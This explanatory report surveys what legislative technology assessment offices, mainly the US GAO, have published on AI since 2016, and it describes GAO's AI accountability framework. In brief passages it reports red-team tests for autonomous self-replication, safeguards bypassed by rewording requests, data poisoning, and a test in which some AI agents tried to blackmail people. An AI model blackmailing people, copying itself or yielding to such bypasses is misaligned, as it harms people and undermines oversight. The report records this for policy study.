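# What Legislatures' Technology Assessment Offices Have Said About Artificial Intelligence Since 2016

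## Who assesses AI for legislatures, and how are the reports made?

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's effects on society, the economy and the environment, and of the policy choices those effects raise. Several legislatures, including the US Congress, the European Parliament and the national parliaments of the United Kingdom, Germany and France, have an office that does this work for their members. Few members are scientists, but they all have to vote on subjects such as nuclear waste, gene editing and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2016, the offices of all five legislatures have published reports on AI, on topics as different as drug development and autonomous weapons.

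Technology assessment for legislatures began in 1972, when the US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment. In *Science Advice to Parliaments*, Grunwald (2026) attributes this to growing awareness that technology does unintended harm, and to Congress's worry that the president and the federal departments, with their larger staffs and better access to scientists, were gaining an advantage over it. Congress closed the office in 1995 by cutting off its funding, but by then several European parliaments had set up their own.

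### Assessments, audits and inquiries

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, began doing technology assessments in 2002. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines technology assessment broadly, including an innovation's indirect and delayed effects as well as the obvious ones.

Assessments are only part of GAO's work, and they differ from its audit reports. In an audit, GAO's staff review how federal agencies run a programme and usually make formal recommendations to those agencies. GAO then tracks whether the agencies carry them out. In an assessment, the staff may instead set out policy options, which are possible actions for anyone able to take them, such as Congress, an agency, a standards body or a company. The staff describe the advantages and drawbacks of each option, but GAO doesn't endorse any of them.

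Politicians run committee inquiries. In the UK, cross-party committees of members publish conclusions and recommendations, and the government has to respond (Bennett 2026, *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*). A government strategy comes from the executive and sets out what ministers or a president intend to do. For example, the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of October 2016 set priorities for federal research.

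Academic reviews are closer in content to these reports, but scholars write them mainly for other scholars and usually try to cover the literature. Researchers at the UK office read only enough to find the main themes and the people worth interviewing. They then talk to companies, public interest groups and civil servants as well as academics, because members want to know how the evidence bears on a decision.

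### Who asks, who writes and who approves

GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team dates from January 2019. A committee or member can request an assessment, a law can require one, or GAO's head, the Comptroller General, can start one. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team often acts on its own initiative to anticipate what several committees will want. GAO staff write the text, and internal reviewers check its methods and legal soundness. Members who requested the work hear the likely findings before publication but do not vote on them.

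The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) also writes its own reports, but it has only 13 permanent staff, compared with the 175 GAO projected for its science team in 2025. Members of both Houses, their staff and parliamentary teams can suggest topics. A board of parliamentarians and outside experts discusses the proposals, but under POST's *Editorial policy* the authors and the head of POST decide which topics to cover and what to include. The authors offer no conclusions or recommendations of their own.

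Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, hires a research institute to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). The contract lasts five years, and the same institute, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has held it since 1990, often with partners. Any committee or parliamentary group can propose a topic. About every 18 months, the Bundestag chooses roughly 12 topics from 40 to 50 proposals. According to TAB's *The Rapporteurs group TA*, the selection starts with one member from each political group on the research committee. These members work by consensus, and then the full committee decides. Grunwald, who heads TAB, defends the consensus rule as a way to stop the majority from excluding the minority's topics. The rule presumably also lets a group hold up a topic it dislikes.

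TAB writes the report, drawing on expert opinions from outside institutions, and the research committee approves it. Approval means only that TAB has done the work the Bundestag commissioned. Political debate about the content comes afterwards. TAB itself only sets out options.

Politicians are in charge of the programme at the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), and contractors do most of the research. The panel has 27 members, according to the European Parliament, and bears political responsibility for STOA's work, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. Committees and individual members send in proposals, which the panel can accept, merge, rewrite or reject, as STOA's *Projects* sets out. The contractors are universities, consultancies or individual researchers, and they usually produce a set of policy options.

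France is the exception because the members of its parliamentary office for science and technology (OPECST), 18 deputies and 18 senators, write the reports themselves. The leadership of either chamber, or a parliamentary committee, refers a topic to the office, which picks rapporteurs from among its members, usually a deputy and a senator, one from the majority and one from the opposition. The Assemblée nationale's *L’Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques* lists the rapporteurs' powers, which include inspecting state bodies and demanding documents. In 2011, two rapporteurs made unannounced visits to nuclear power stations. Rapporteurs present their conclusions and recommendations to the whole office, which votes on whether to publish them.

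An OPECST report resembles a committee inquiry, and politicians put their names to its recommendations. The other four offices have rules that restrict recommendations in their assessments, so the absence of recommendations in a POST briefing on an AI risk is not evidence that POST thought the risk was small.

These offices meet through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). EPTA's *Full Members* page lists 14 full members, all European, and 10 associates, including the United States. EPTA has no legislature of its own to advise, and its members pool their national work. Their joint report on AI and democracy compares national policies. For that report, 19 members each covered the same three topics for their own country or region. The Norwegian Board of Technology, Norway's assessment office, then wrote a synthesis for policymakers (EPTA, 2024).

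### From request to briefing

Bennett, who runs POST, gives the fullest account of how a single report is made, in this case a POSTnote, the office's standard briefing. It is an insider's description of how the process should work, but it is specific.

POST first adds suggestions to a longlist. It consults Parliament's other research teams to avoid duplication, then ranks the proposals by their usefulness to members, their timeliness, what POST's method would add and whether the parliamentary libraries already cover the subject. After the board discusses the shortlist, POST announces the project and invites experts to contribute, usually for six to eight weeks.

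The main researcher is usually a PhD student on a 13-week fellowship, working under a permanent member of staff. The fellow spends the first three weeks scoping and reading, and interviews up to 15 people between weeks two and five. If more people need to be consulted, the fellow groups them into roundtables. A first draft is due by week eight, with a strict limit of 3,600 words, plus a summary that legislators can read on its own.

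The draft then goes through three rounds of review. Two parliamentary colleagues check it for impartiality and clarity. By week ten it goes to outside reviewers, including academics, interested parties and the government department or regulator concerned. They have ten working days, and POST asks them to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus. In week 13 the head of POST and a professional editor read the final version. POST publishes it online, puts printed copies in the parliamentary libraries and sends it to anyone who asked for it. Members and committee staff can then ask the authors questions in confidence.

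This method lets a very small office take on almost any subject, but the briefing then depends on who answers the call and whom one student can reach in about a month.

GAO puts more effort into finding and consulting experts. It has a contract with the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, to help find them. It typically convenes the experts for a meeting and later asks the same people to review the draft. For its first AI assessment, in 2018, GAO drew on a forum of people from universities, industry, government and non-profit groups. A team that wants to include policy options must first define a policy objective, the overall aim that the options should serve. Before publication, an analyst from outside the team checks the source of every piece of information in the draft.

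TAB gets outside expertise by commissioning opinions. Its *Working method* also provides for workshops in the Bundestag on interim results, so members may hear about a project well before the final report.

All this takes time, so most of the offices have added short formats. OPECST modelled its four-page notes on British practice. The page counts for STOA are from STOA (2014) and may have changed since.

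| Body | Product | Typical length and production time |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Technology assessment | In-depth report; some recent ones more concise |
| GAO | Science & Tech Spotlight | 2 pages; about 3 months |
| STOA | Study | About 100 pages |
| STOA | Options brief | 4 pages |
| POST | POSTnote | Up to 3,600 words plus summary; 3 to 6 months |
| TAB | Full project report | Several hundred pages in the early years |
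| TAB | TA-Kompakt study | Shorter report on a shorter schedule |
| OPECST | Full report | Several hundred pages; 6 to 18 months |
| OPECST | Scientific note | 4 pages plus annexes; 4 to 8 weeks |
| EPTA | Joint report | Members' contributions; synthesis chapter in 2024 |

Speed matters more for AI than for most subjects. POST does not normally update a briefing after publication, so a 2020 briefing read in 2026 still describes the technology as it was in 2020.

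### The kinds of AI in question

The reports use several overlapping labels for AI. Most of the systems they describe rely on machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as finding tumours in scans. General AI, or AGI, would match or exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks, though the offices do not all define it the same way. Generative AI produces new content. GAO lists text, images, audio and video, and adds that in drug development it can design new molecules. An AI agent plans and takes actions, using software or equipment, to reach a goal. For example, a user might ask one to arrange a trip, and it would look up the flights and buy the tickets.

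Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the frontier models of 2020 would not qualify today. One system can fit several of these descriptions. For example, a leading chatbot that books flights is generative AI, an AI agent and frontier AI.

### Why 2016, and what followed

The year 2016 is a reasonable place to start, though no single event makes it the beginning. In March, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and AI became front-page news. In June, STOA published a study on the ethics of robots and other computer-controlled machines. In October, the White House issued its research plan and a House of Commons committee reported on robotics and AI.

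Starting this report at the release of ChatGPT in autumn 2022 would leave out everything the offices wrote before the EU began drafting its AI Act. STOA's *AI-related activities* page credits that release with bringing AI into general debate, but it dates STOA's own work on the subject to before 2019.

The main reports up to 2025 are listed below, with French and German titles translated. Two entries are not technology assessments. The Enquete Commission was a temporary Bundestag body in which members of parliament and outside experts sat and voted together. GAO's accountability framework is a guide for agencies and auditors.

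| Date | Title | Body |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* | STOA |
| March 2017 | *For a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence* | OPECST |
| March 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Opportunities, Challenges, and Implications* | GAO |
| March 2018 | *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?* | STOA |
| December 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (drug development) | GAO |
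| March 2020 | *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | STOA |
| October 2020 | *Autonomous Weapon Systems* | TAB |
| October 2020 | Final report on artificial intelligence | Enquete Commission |
| November 2020 | *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (patient care) | GAO |
| June 2021 | *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework* | GAO |
| April 2023 | *ChatGPT and Other Computer Models for Language Processing* | TAB |
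| January 2024 | *Policy Implications of Artificial Intelligence* | POST |
| October 2024 | *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* | EPTA |
| November 2024 | *ChatGPT, and Then What?* | OPECST |
| April 2025 | *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* | GAO |

OPECST returned to AI in 2026. EPTA's list of new projects that November included a TAB study of the potential and risks of AI agents.

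## What did the GAO's technology assessments conclude about AI?

GAO published its first assessment of AI in March 2018 and its most recent in November 2026, and its broad conclusions changed little. It found that AI helps with many kinds of work, but also makes mistakes, picks up bias from the data it learns from, and helps attackers as well as defenders. GAO was far less certain how large these effects are, often because nobody had collected the data or because companies kept it private.

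GAO first assessed AI in sectors such as policing and banking, turned to generative AI models in 2023, and in 2026 took up how the United States compares with other countries.

### Four sectors and three waves

GAO gives many of its AI reports the same main title, with different subtitles. The House science committee received the first, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in March of that year. It draws on a two-day forum in Washington in July 2017, where each of 21 experts gave at least one presentation. Before the forum, GAO sent them profiles of AI in cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. It chose these sectors because AI serves a different purpose in each and the stakes are high in all of them. GAO staff also conducted interviews and reviewed the literature, and two experts who had not attended the forum checked the draft.

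GAO used a scheme from John Launchbury of DARPA, the US military's research agency, that divides AI into three waves. In the first, experts write rules and a computer follows them, as tax software does. These programs reason well within their rules but can't learn. Second-wave systems, such as voice assistants and self-driving cars, use machine learning. They classify and predict well, but they barely reason, and users can't see why they reached an answer. Third-wave systems would combine the strengths of the first two, cope with unfamiliar situations and explain their decisions. GAO's example was a ship that could navigate for months without human help. Launchbury thought this wave was just beginning.

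The GAO found that AI tools could already help find and patch cybersecurity weaknesses and detect attacks, though the most common systems still ran on hand-written rules and people had to confirm what the newer ones flagged. It said that fully self-driving cars might arrive within a decade and that regulators would need ways to test them. It also concluded that lenders could use new kinds of data to assess the credit risk of people with no credit history, provided the resulting decisions complied with fair lending law.

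GAO reported mixed evidence on AI in criminal justice. Police and courts were using software to predict where crimes would happen, identify suspects' faces and estimate who would reoffend. GAO cited a 2017 working paper in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated using machine learning to decide which defendants should wait for trial at home. The method could cut crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without raising crime. But a forum participant cited reporting by Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, who had found racial bias in software that courts and parole boards used. Another participant argued that the software should be compared with current practice, which is also biased, rather than with perfection, and GAO did not resolve the disagreement.

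The participants wanted policymakers to look at encouraging organisations to share data, improving safety and security, updating regulation, and deciding how much risk is acceptable. They also wanted more research, including on AI's effects on jobs and on systems that can explain their decisions. These suggestions were very general and didn't specify what a bill should contain.

AI's effects on the economy were also hard to predict. One participant told GAO that no one collects the data needed to measure them. Accenture, a consultancy, had estimated that AI could raise labour productivity in 12 developed countries by up to 40 percent and double their growth rates by 2035, but GAO had no way to check such figures against measured effects.

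GAO presented the report as a summary of experts' views, which it warned were not necessarily its own. The report uses "forum participants" whenever more than one person contributed to a point, so some findings may reflect the views of only two of the 21 participants.

### Health care and policy options

Between 2019 and 2022, GAO published three assessments of AI in health care, on drug development, patient care and diagnostics. Because the subject was narrower, GAO could go beyond identifying areas of concern and offer policy options.

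In 2018, GAO treated data sharing simply as something to encourage. Its November 2020 report on patient care described both the benefits and the drawbacks of an option for policymakers to widen access to high-quality health data. Developers could build tools on records that better represent the whole population, which would reduce bias. But wider access would also increase privacy and security risks and be expensive to organise, and companies with valuable data might refuse to join.

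### Generative AI as its developers describe it

In 2018, GAO gave online chatbots as an example of narrow AI because they answered questions about a single product or service. By 2023, chatbots could write speeches and computer code, and more than 100 million people were using them. GAO responded that June with a Spotlight called *Generative AI* (2023).

The Spotlight covered the main opportunities, such as summarising information and automating office work, and a longer list of problems. Generative AI produces believable falsehoods, known as hallucinations. It can help design new chemical weapons as well as new drugs, and help unskilled attackers write better code. GAO could not say how copyright law would apply, or whether the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post would cover text written by an AI system. Spotlights do not include policy options, so this one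 ended with questions, such as which standards could be used to judge how developers train their models.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, was the first in a series of reports GAO planned after Senators Gary Peters and Ed Markey asked for a longer assessment. GAO staff interviewed eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All eight had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage AI's risks. The staff also read the companies' documents and research published since 2022.

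This report mostly explains how the models work. They are much larger than older AI models and learn from far more data. Training one large model can take tens of thousands of processors running for months and cost several hundred million dollars. Developers then refine the model. In one method, people rank its answers and developers adjust it towards the ones people prefer. In another, a second AI system gives the feedback, following a short list of principles. GAO pointed out that either method could also push a model towards harmful behaviour.

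Launchbury expected third-wave systems to be both more versatile and better at explaining their outputs. Generative models are far more versatile than older AI, but GAO found that it is usually harder to tell why they produced a particular answer. Larger models may also have abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones, and developers may notice these only after release.

The report also lists possible uses in software, business, education and health care, most of them with a drawback. For example, an AI tool might give students personal feedback on their essays, but it might also give them biased information. GAO took the list from the literature and said that it "did not independently confirm these capabilities" or judge how mature the applications were. It considered both the benefits and the risks of many applications still unclear.

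The second report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 2024, covered what developers do to make their models safe. GAO found five common practices. Developers run standard tests called benchmarks, have mixed teams of specialists review a model before release, write privacy and safety policies, monitor use after release, and do red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Several companies said their red teams tested whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whether it could hack, and whether it could copy itself without human help, which is called autonomous replication.

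All of these practices have weaknesses. Benchmark questions can leak into the training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. One expert told GAO that a company might not use its mixed teams on every model. Users can get around safeguards by rewording a request, which takes no programming skill. In another kind of attack, data poisoning, someone plants misleading material where developers will later collect it for training. The volume of data makes this hard to spot.

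GAO said it had described the practices without testing whether they work, and that their effectiveness "may not be fully known". The companies said much of their training data came from the public internet, but they gave few details and treated the rest as a trade secret. GAO therefore could not evaluate whether they followed their own policies when selecting data, or tell how much copyrighted material they had used. An expert said companies had become less open about training data over time.

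The October report is a good guide to what leading developers said they were doing in 2024, but it is weak evidence that their models were safe, because most of its information comes from those developers.

GAO ran into the same secrecy in its third report, published in April 2025, on the effects of generative AI on the environment and on people. Training and running the models can use a great deal of energy and water, but developers generally don't report how much. Most published estimates covered the energy used in training and the resulting carbon emissions, and few covered water use. GAO also described five risks to people: unsafe systems, loss of privacy, weak cybersecurity, unintended bias and a lack of accountability. It said definitive statements about these risks were difficult to make because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical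 information.

### Generative AI inside the government

The fourth report in the series, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a performance audit and not a technology assessment, although it makes no new recommendations. It examines how federal agencies were using generative AI. GAO had its own data for this report because the law requires agencies to list their AI uses. It reviewed the 2023 and 2024 lists from 11 agencies, and asked officials at those agencies and the Defense Department, which does not have to publish a list, about the difficulties they faced.

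The 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses rose from 32 (about 6 percent of the total) to 282 (25 percent). Most, 61 percent, supported internal operations, such as drafting text, searching for information and summarising reports. Another 15 percent were in government services and 9 percent in health. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, was developing a system to help process medical images.

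These numbers count projects, including many that had hardly started. Of the 282 generative AI uses, agencies had only documented a need and a purpose for 84 and were still buying or developing another 75. They had already retired some of the remaining 123. The lists also had errors and gaps. Veterans Affairs did not check GAO's count of its generative AI uses in time, and the totals for the Energy Department and NASA fell partly because the government had clarified its definition of research and development. GAO considered the lists reliable enough for a general overview. Use clearly grew fast, but the ninefold increase is imprecise.

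When GAO asked about obstacles, more officials brought up federal rules than the technology's errors:

| Difficulty | Agencies reporting it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policy does not fit generative AI or gets in its way | 10 |
| Getting enough computing power and other technical resources | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training staff | 6 |
| Keeping rules on appropriate use up to date | 6 |
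| Biased or false outputs | 5 |
| Data security rules that may prevent some research | 5 |

The officials were describing what made generative AI hard for them to adopt, not ranking its risks, and an agency can easily underestimate a problem it has not yet noticed. Defense Department and NASA officials also told GAO that some users did not understand how the systems produced their results and trusted them too much.

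GAO has continued with more conventional audits. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) looked at how agencies buy AI and urged them to collect lessons from past purchases and apply them to new ones. An October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, partly fills the gap that the Defense Department left in the 2025 count. Department officials put its AI uses at 378 as of February 2026. GAO will probably do more of this work, since its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes monitoring the government's use of AI and hiring AI experts, as Will (2026) reported in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*.

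### Deepfakes, agents and misuse

GAO used Spotlights to cover particular problems while it worked on the long reports. *Combating Deepfakes* (2024) found that tools for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, had limited effectiveness outside the laboratory. Watermarks and other ways of marking genuine content might slow the spread of disinformation, but they also had problems. Even a perfect detector would not be enough, because identifying a fake does not by itself prevent the abuse. This warning is useful for legislators who might expect a labelling law to solve the whole problem.

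In September 2025 GAO published a Spotlight, *AI Agents*. It said agents could process customers' returns, schedule repairs, enter data and fly drones to monitor wildfires. It was concerned that agents could misunderstand a goal or pursue it unethically, and mentioned a test in which some tried to blackmail people. GAO also said many existing tests were unsuitable for agents because they did not cover how an agent interacts with other systems.

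GAO's Spotlight *AI Agents* (2025) described agents as limited to specific purposes, such as writing software or driving cars. That description soon went out of date. According to a note in it, the Spotlight is not an audit product, and GAO may revise it as the technology advances.

*Malicious Use of Generative AI*, which GAO published in December 2025, concluded that attackers had many effective techniques and that no generative AI system was immune, even with safeguards in place. It said developers would have to keep improving their defences. GAO asked what federal agencies and businesses should do about this vulnerability as they build generative AI into their computer systems.

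In *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, GAO reported that its own investigators had covertly used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. Unlike the 2024 assessment, this investigation provided evidence about safeguards that did not depend on the developers' word, though it was not itself a technology assessment.

### Competition between countries

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) addresses the concern that countries that fall behind in AI could lose economic advantages and influence. GAO defined competitiveness as how well a country develops or uses AI compared with others. The report provides a framework that analysts in government, universities or companies can use to measure where the United States stands, but it does not determine whether the country is ahead.

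GAO developed the method from published research and from interviews, a survey and meetings with experts. It sorted the many relevant factors into four pillars:

- Science and technology, including research and development
- Human capital, including the workforce
- Governance, including laws, regulations and policies
- Economy, including investment and financing

An analyst then works through four steps: choosing which outcomes of competitiveness to study, finding indicators for them, analysing the data, and developing policy options and writing up the results. For example, if members of Congress wanted to help American companies export AI, an analyst could take influence over global technology standards as the outcome, choose ways to measure it, rank the United States against its peers and use the ranking to suggest policies.

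The result depends heavily on the first two steps. A country might lead in research but lag in training workers, so two analysts could follow the method correctly and reach opposite conclusions. GAO acknowledged that it is difficult to decide which factors matter most. The framework is flexible enough to use for many questions, but that flexibility also lets someone choose the outcome that suits their argument.

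The framework also treats risk differently. In 2018, deciding how much risk to accept was one of the four main policy areas. In 2026, GAO mentioned job losses and energy use as things the country needs to consider to be competitive. The difference follows from the question GAO had been asked, and its other reports from the same period show that it was still concerned about harm.

### Cybersecurity, eight years on

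GAO's newest assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, covers one of the original four sectors again. It examines how AI helps attackers and defenders, what difficulties defenders face and what policymakers could do. GAO staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days.

AI has made cyberattacks faster, more precise and more convincing. In February 2026, according to industry reports that GAO analysed, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The victims' devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so ordinary precautions might have stopped much of it. In June, other attackers used several AI agents to test malicious software against security products. Agents can now carry out several stages of an attack with little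 human help, whereas the previous year's Spotlight described much more limited tools.

Defenders have gained too, using generative AI to find weaknesses in code and to sort quickly through large amounts of network data. But GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in either attack or defence, and its findings do not show which side has gained more.

GAO set out 16 policy options under four goals: closing gaps in security guidance, filling gaps in research, governing AI tools from purchase to use, and strengthening the workforce. These options are much more specific than the 2018 policy areas. One would require a person to authorise important actions before an AI security tool takes them. Another would have organisations keep a predictable fallback, such as rule-based software or manual procedures, in case the AI fails. In 2018, rule-based software was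 still the most common kind of AI in cybersecurity, and the need for people to step in was considered a drawback of the newer tools.

Attacks are getting faster, so a defender who waits for human approval may act too late. A stricter option would restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in important functions until someone has certified it. That would avoid relying on an untested system in an emergency, but certification needs an agreed test, and GAO had just found that none exists for generative AI in cybersecurity. Congress could fund the research first, another of the 16 options, and let agencies decide in the meantime how far to trust the tools they already have.

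## How does the GAO's AI accountability framework work, and who has applied it?

GAO published its AI accountability framework in June 2021 to help managers and auditors check whether an organisation runs an AI system responsibly. Unlike GAO's technology assessments and audit reports, it contains no policy options and no recommendations to a particular agency.

GAO has recommended the framework repeatedly since then, but examples of anyone using it to examine a real system are harder to find. The clearest is a 2024 audit of a single tool at the Department of Homeland Security.

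### Where the framework came from

By 2020, governments and companies had published many lists of AI principles, such as fairness and transparency. GAO found little information on how an outsider could check whether anyone followed them. Opaque software and vendors' secrecy make this harder.

The Comptroller General held a two-day forum on AI accountability in September 2020 with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and non-profit groups. GAO staff also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. They counted something as a "key practice" if at least two independent sources described it as important, and they asked the forum participants to check the draft. This method can show that experts favour a practice, but not that it prevents harm.

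Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, called the report the first of its kind to turn broad aspirations into practices, procedures and questions, according to AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*. GAO drew on an earlier guide to auditing machine learning, which the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK had published in October 2020.

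### Principles, practices and questions

The framework has four principles, with 31 key practices beneath them.

| Principle | Aim | Key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set goals, assign responsibility and manage risk | 9 |
| Data | Use reliable data that represent the people affected | 8 |
| Performance | Produce results that fit the programme's objectives | 9 |
| Monitoring | Keep the system reliable and relevant over time | 5 |

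Each practice comes with questions, followed by procedures that specify which documents an auditor should collect, what to look for in them and whom to interview. For example, one governance practice is to write down the system's technical specifications. Its first question is "What challenge/constraint is the AI system intended to solve?" The auditor then collects the specifications and test plans, compares them with the programme's goals, and interviews managers and developers. Other questions include "Who is responsible for testing the AI system?"

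GAO's framework leaves out exact criteria and acceptable levels of performance because many of these depend on what the system is for. An auditor therefore has to judge a system against the agency's own goals, the law and any standards in that field. If the agency's goals are vague, an auditor would find it hard to fail the agency on performance, but should already have failed it on governance for that vagueness.

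### A worked example: ranking benefit claims

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 disability claims a month, more than its staff can read promptly. It builds a model that scores each claim for urgency, and staff start with the highest scores. A claimant with a low score may wait for months, even though the model isn't used to reject claims.

The auditor starts with governance and asks for the strategic plan. The plan should set a goal the agency can measure, such as "decide 95 percent of urgent claims within ten days", because a goal like "help people faster" is too vague to check. Organisation charts and meeting minutes should show who can change the ranking and whether those people meet. The agency would fail if it had no measurable goal, no plan for the risks of using AI, or nobody with the authority to correct the model.

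For the data principle, the auditor requests records of where the training data came from and a sample to check for errors and missing groups. The auditor also needs to know what the developers used to measure urgency. GAO cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The benefits agency could make a similar mistake by treating frequent phone calls as a sign of urgency, since some of the people in most trouble may be unable to call. The agency would also fail on the data principle if it could not say where its data came from or had never checked them.

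The auditor would next test the model's performance. Suppose the model ranks 91 percent of claims correctly overall, but 9,000 of the claims arrived online and 1,000 on paper, and it is right about 95 percent of the online claims and only 55 percent of the paper ones. If older people file most of the paper claims, the overall figure hides a serious problem, which is why GAO suggests testing accuracy separately for each demographic group. The auditor would also ask for staff workloads and the written procedures for supervising the model, because written procedures don't provide real supervision if nobody ever looks at the bottom of the queue.

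Monitoring covers what happens after launch. GAO distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as they would if a pandemic brought in claims unlike any in the training data. In model drift, the relationship between inputs and outputs changes, as it might if new eligibility rules made a once routine claim urgent. The agency should have decided in advance how much drift it will accept, and it should keep a log of corrections. An agency would fail if it set no limit, or if its own reports showed accuracy falling and nobody acted.

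### One tool at Homeland Security

GAO applied the framework this way in an audit published in February 2024. The audit began with the two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's 2022 public list of AI uses. Ten months in, staff at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, told GAO that one of the two was not AI. The department had reviewed the list without confirming that each entry was AI. Candice Wright, a GAO director, told Federal News Network that the error raised the question of whether more should be done to check such lists.

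The other tool flags personal information, such as names and email addresses, in the cyber threat reports that companies and governments share through CISA. An analyst can then remove any details unrelated to the threat. GAO rated 11 of the 31 practices on a five-step scale. "Not implemented" meant that CISA gave no evidence of addressing any of the questions, and "fully implemented" meant that it had addressed all or most of what they covered.

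| Practice | Rating | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Mostly implemented | CISA measured accuracy but not speed, although speed was one of its goals |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially implemented | Written roles did not cover every office involved |
| Stakeholder involvement | Fully implemented | CISA consulted other agencies and outside groups |
| Technical specifications | Fully implemented | Documents explained how the design served the goals |
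| Legal compliance | Fully implemented | CISA carried out privacy reviews |
| Data sources | Not implemented | CISA had no record of the data used to develop the tool |
| Data reliability | Not implemented | Officials knew of no assessment |

Of the other four practices, on performance and monitoring, CISA had fully implemented one and partly carried out the remaining three.

The most instructive failures involved data. Officials thought the developers might have used made-up names, emails and Social Security numbers, but they could not check because the people involved had left, CISA kept records for only three years, and work on the tool had begun in 2015. They still considered the data adequate. GAO could identify the missing records as a problem without seeing the data. It made eight recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them.

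GAO based its ratings on documents and interviews, so they mainly measure how well CISA managed the tool. An agency could keep excellent records about a tool that often misses Social Security numbers. The method is also slow. This audit took 17 months and rated one tool, while the department's list grew from 21 AI uses to 50.

### Audits with other criteria

GAO has also audited AI in government without using the framework as its main source of criteria. In December 2024, it reported on how federal agencies assess the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies. It reviewed 17 risk assessments using criteria from federal policies and guidance.

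GAO left specific privacy criteria out of the framework, so for a March 2026 privacy audit it relied on a panel of 12 experts. They warned that AI can expose personal information in raw data, and that removing such data to protect people may make a system work less well. GAO then checked whether guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI policy for federal agencies, addressed ten of the challenges the experts raised. The guidance addressed training staff and expanding the use of AI systems that protect privacy, but did not fully address the other eight challenges. GAO recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue more guidance or help agencies share what they have learned. OMB did not comment on the draft report, and GAO's *Information Security* page still listed both recommendations as open in April 2026.

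That month's audit of AI purchases mentions the framework only as earlier work. GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies and used OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI as its standard. Officials described problems that GAO, in the framework, had hoped contracts would prevent. A team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share its AI damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights. Another FEMA team used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, then found it could not make the vendor test the product after the purchase. A new contract might have solved that, but officials at Veterans Affairs said new contracts could take two years.

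GAO's choice of criteria makes sense because agencies have to follow OMB's memoranda, while the framework is voluntary. A finding that an agency has broken OMB's rules is presumably harder to dismiss than a finding that it hasn't followed the framework.

### Recommended, cited or used?

GAO officials have promoted the framework in Congress. Ariga (2023) presented it to a Senate committee and warned about the government's shortage of people with digital skills. In *Veterans Affairs*, Harris (2025) recommended it to that department, whose AI uses had risen from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. The testimony summarises the practices but does not rate any of the 229 uses against them. Harris also reported that the department had still not acted on a 2023 recommendation to complete its AI inventory, which makes auditing harder because auditors need to know what a system is before deciding whether to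 examine it.

GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, comes closer to real use of the framework. It lists the framework among the documents that govern GAO's own AI, and in it GAO promises to meet the standards it applies to others. GAO plans to require staff to document the data sources and outside vendors behind each AI use. CISA failed this practice, and GAO was still working on it five years after publishing the framework. GAO rated its own work on data and infrastructure "foundational", the lowest of three levels, and rated no other area above "developing". The strategy shows that GAO has adopted the framework as a guide, but it does not include practice-by-practice ratings like those GAO gave CISA.

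Outside GAO, there is more evidence that the framework was publicized than that it was used. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* introduced it to audit offices in other countries, but this doesn't show that any of them applied it. While the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was writing its own guide to managing AI risks, GAO scientist Dennis Mayo sent a short message to make sure NIST staff knew about GAO's framework. The guide NIST published in January 2023 covers similar topics, but the message alone doesn't show that GAO influenced it. A federal notice asking for public comments, *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), only cites GAO's framework in a footnote.

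### General-purpose models, agents and secret data

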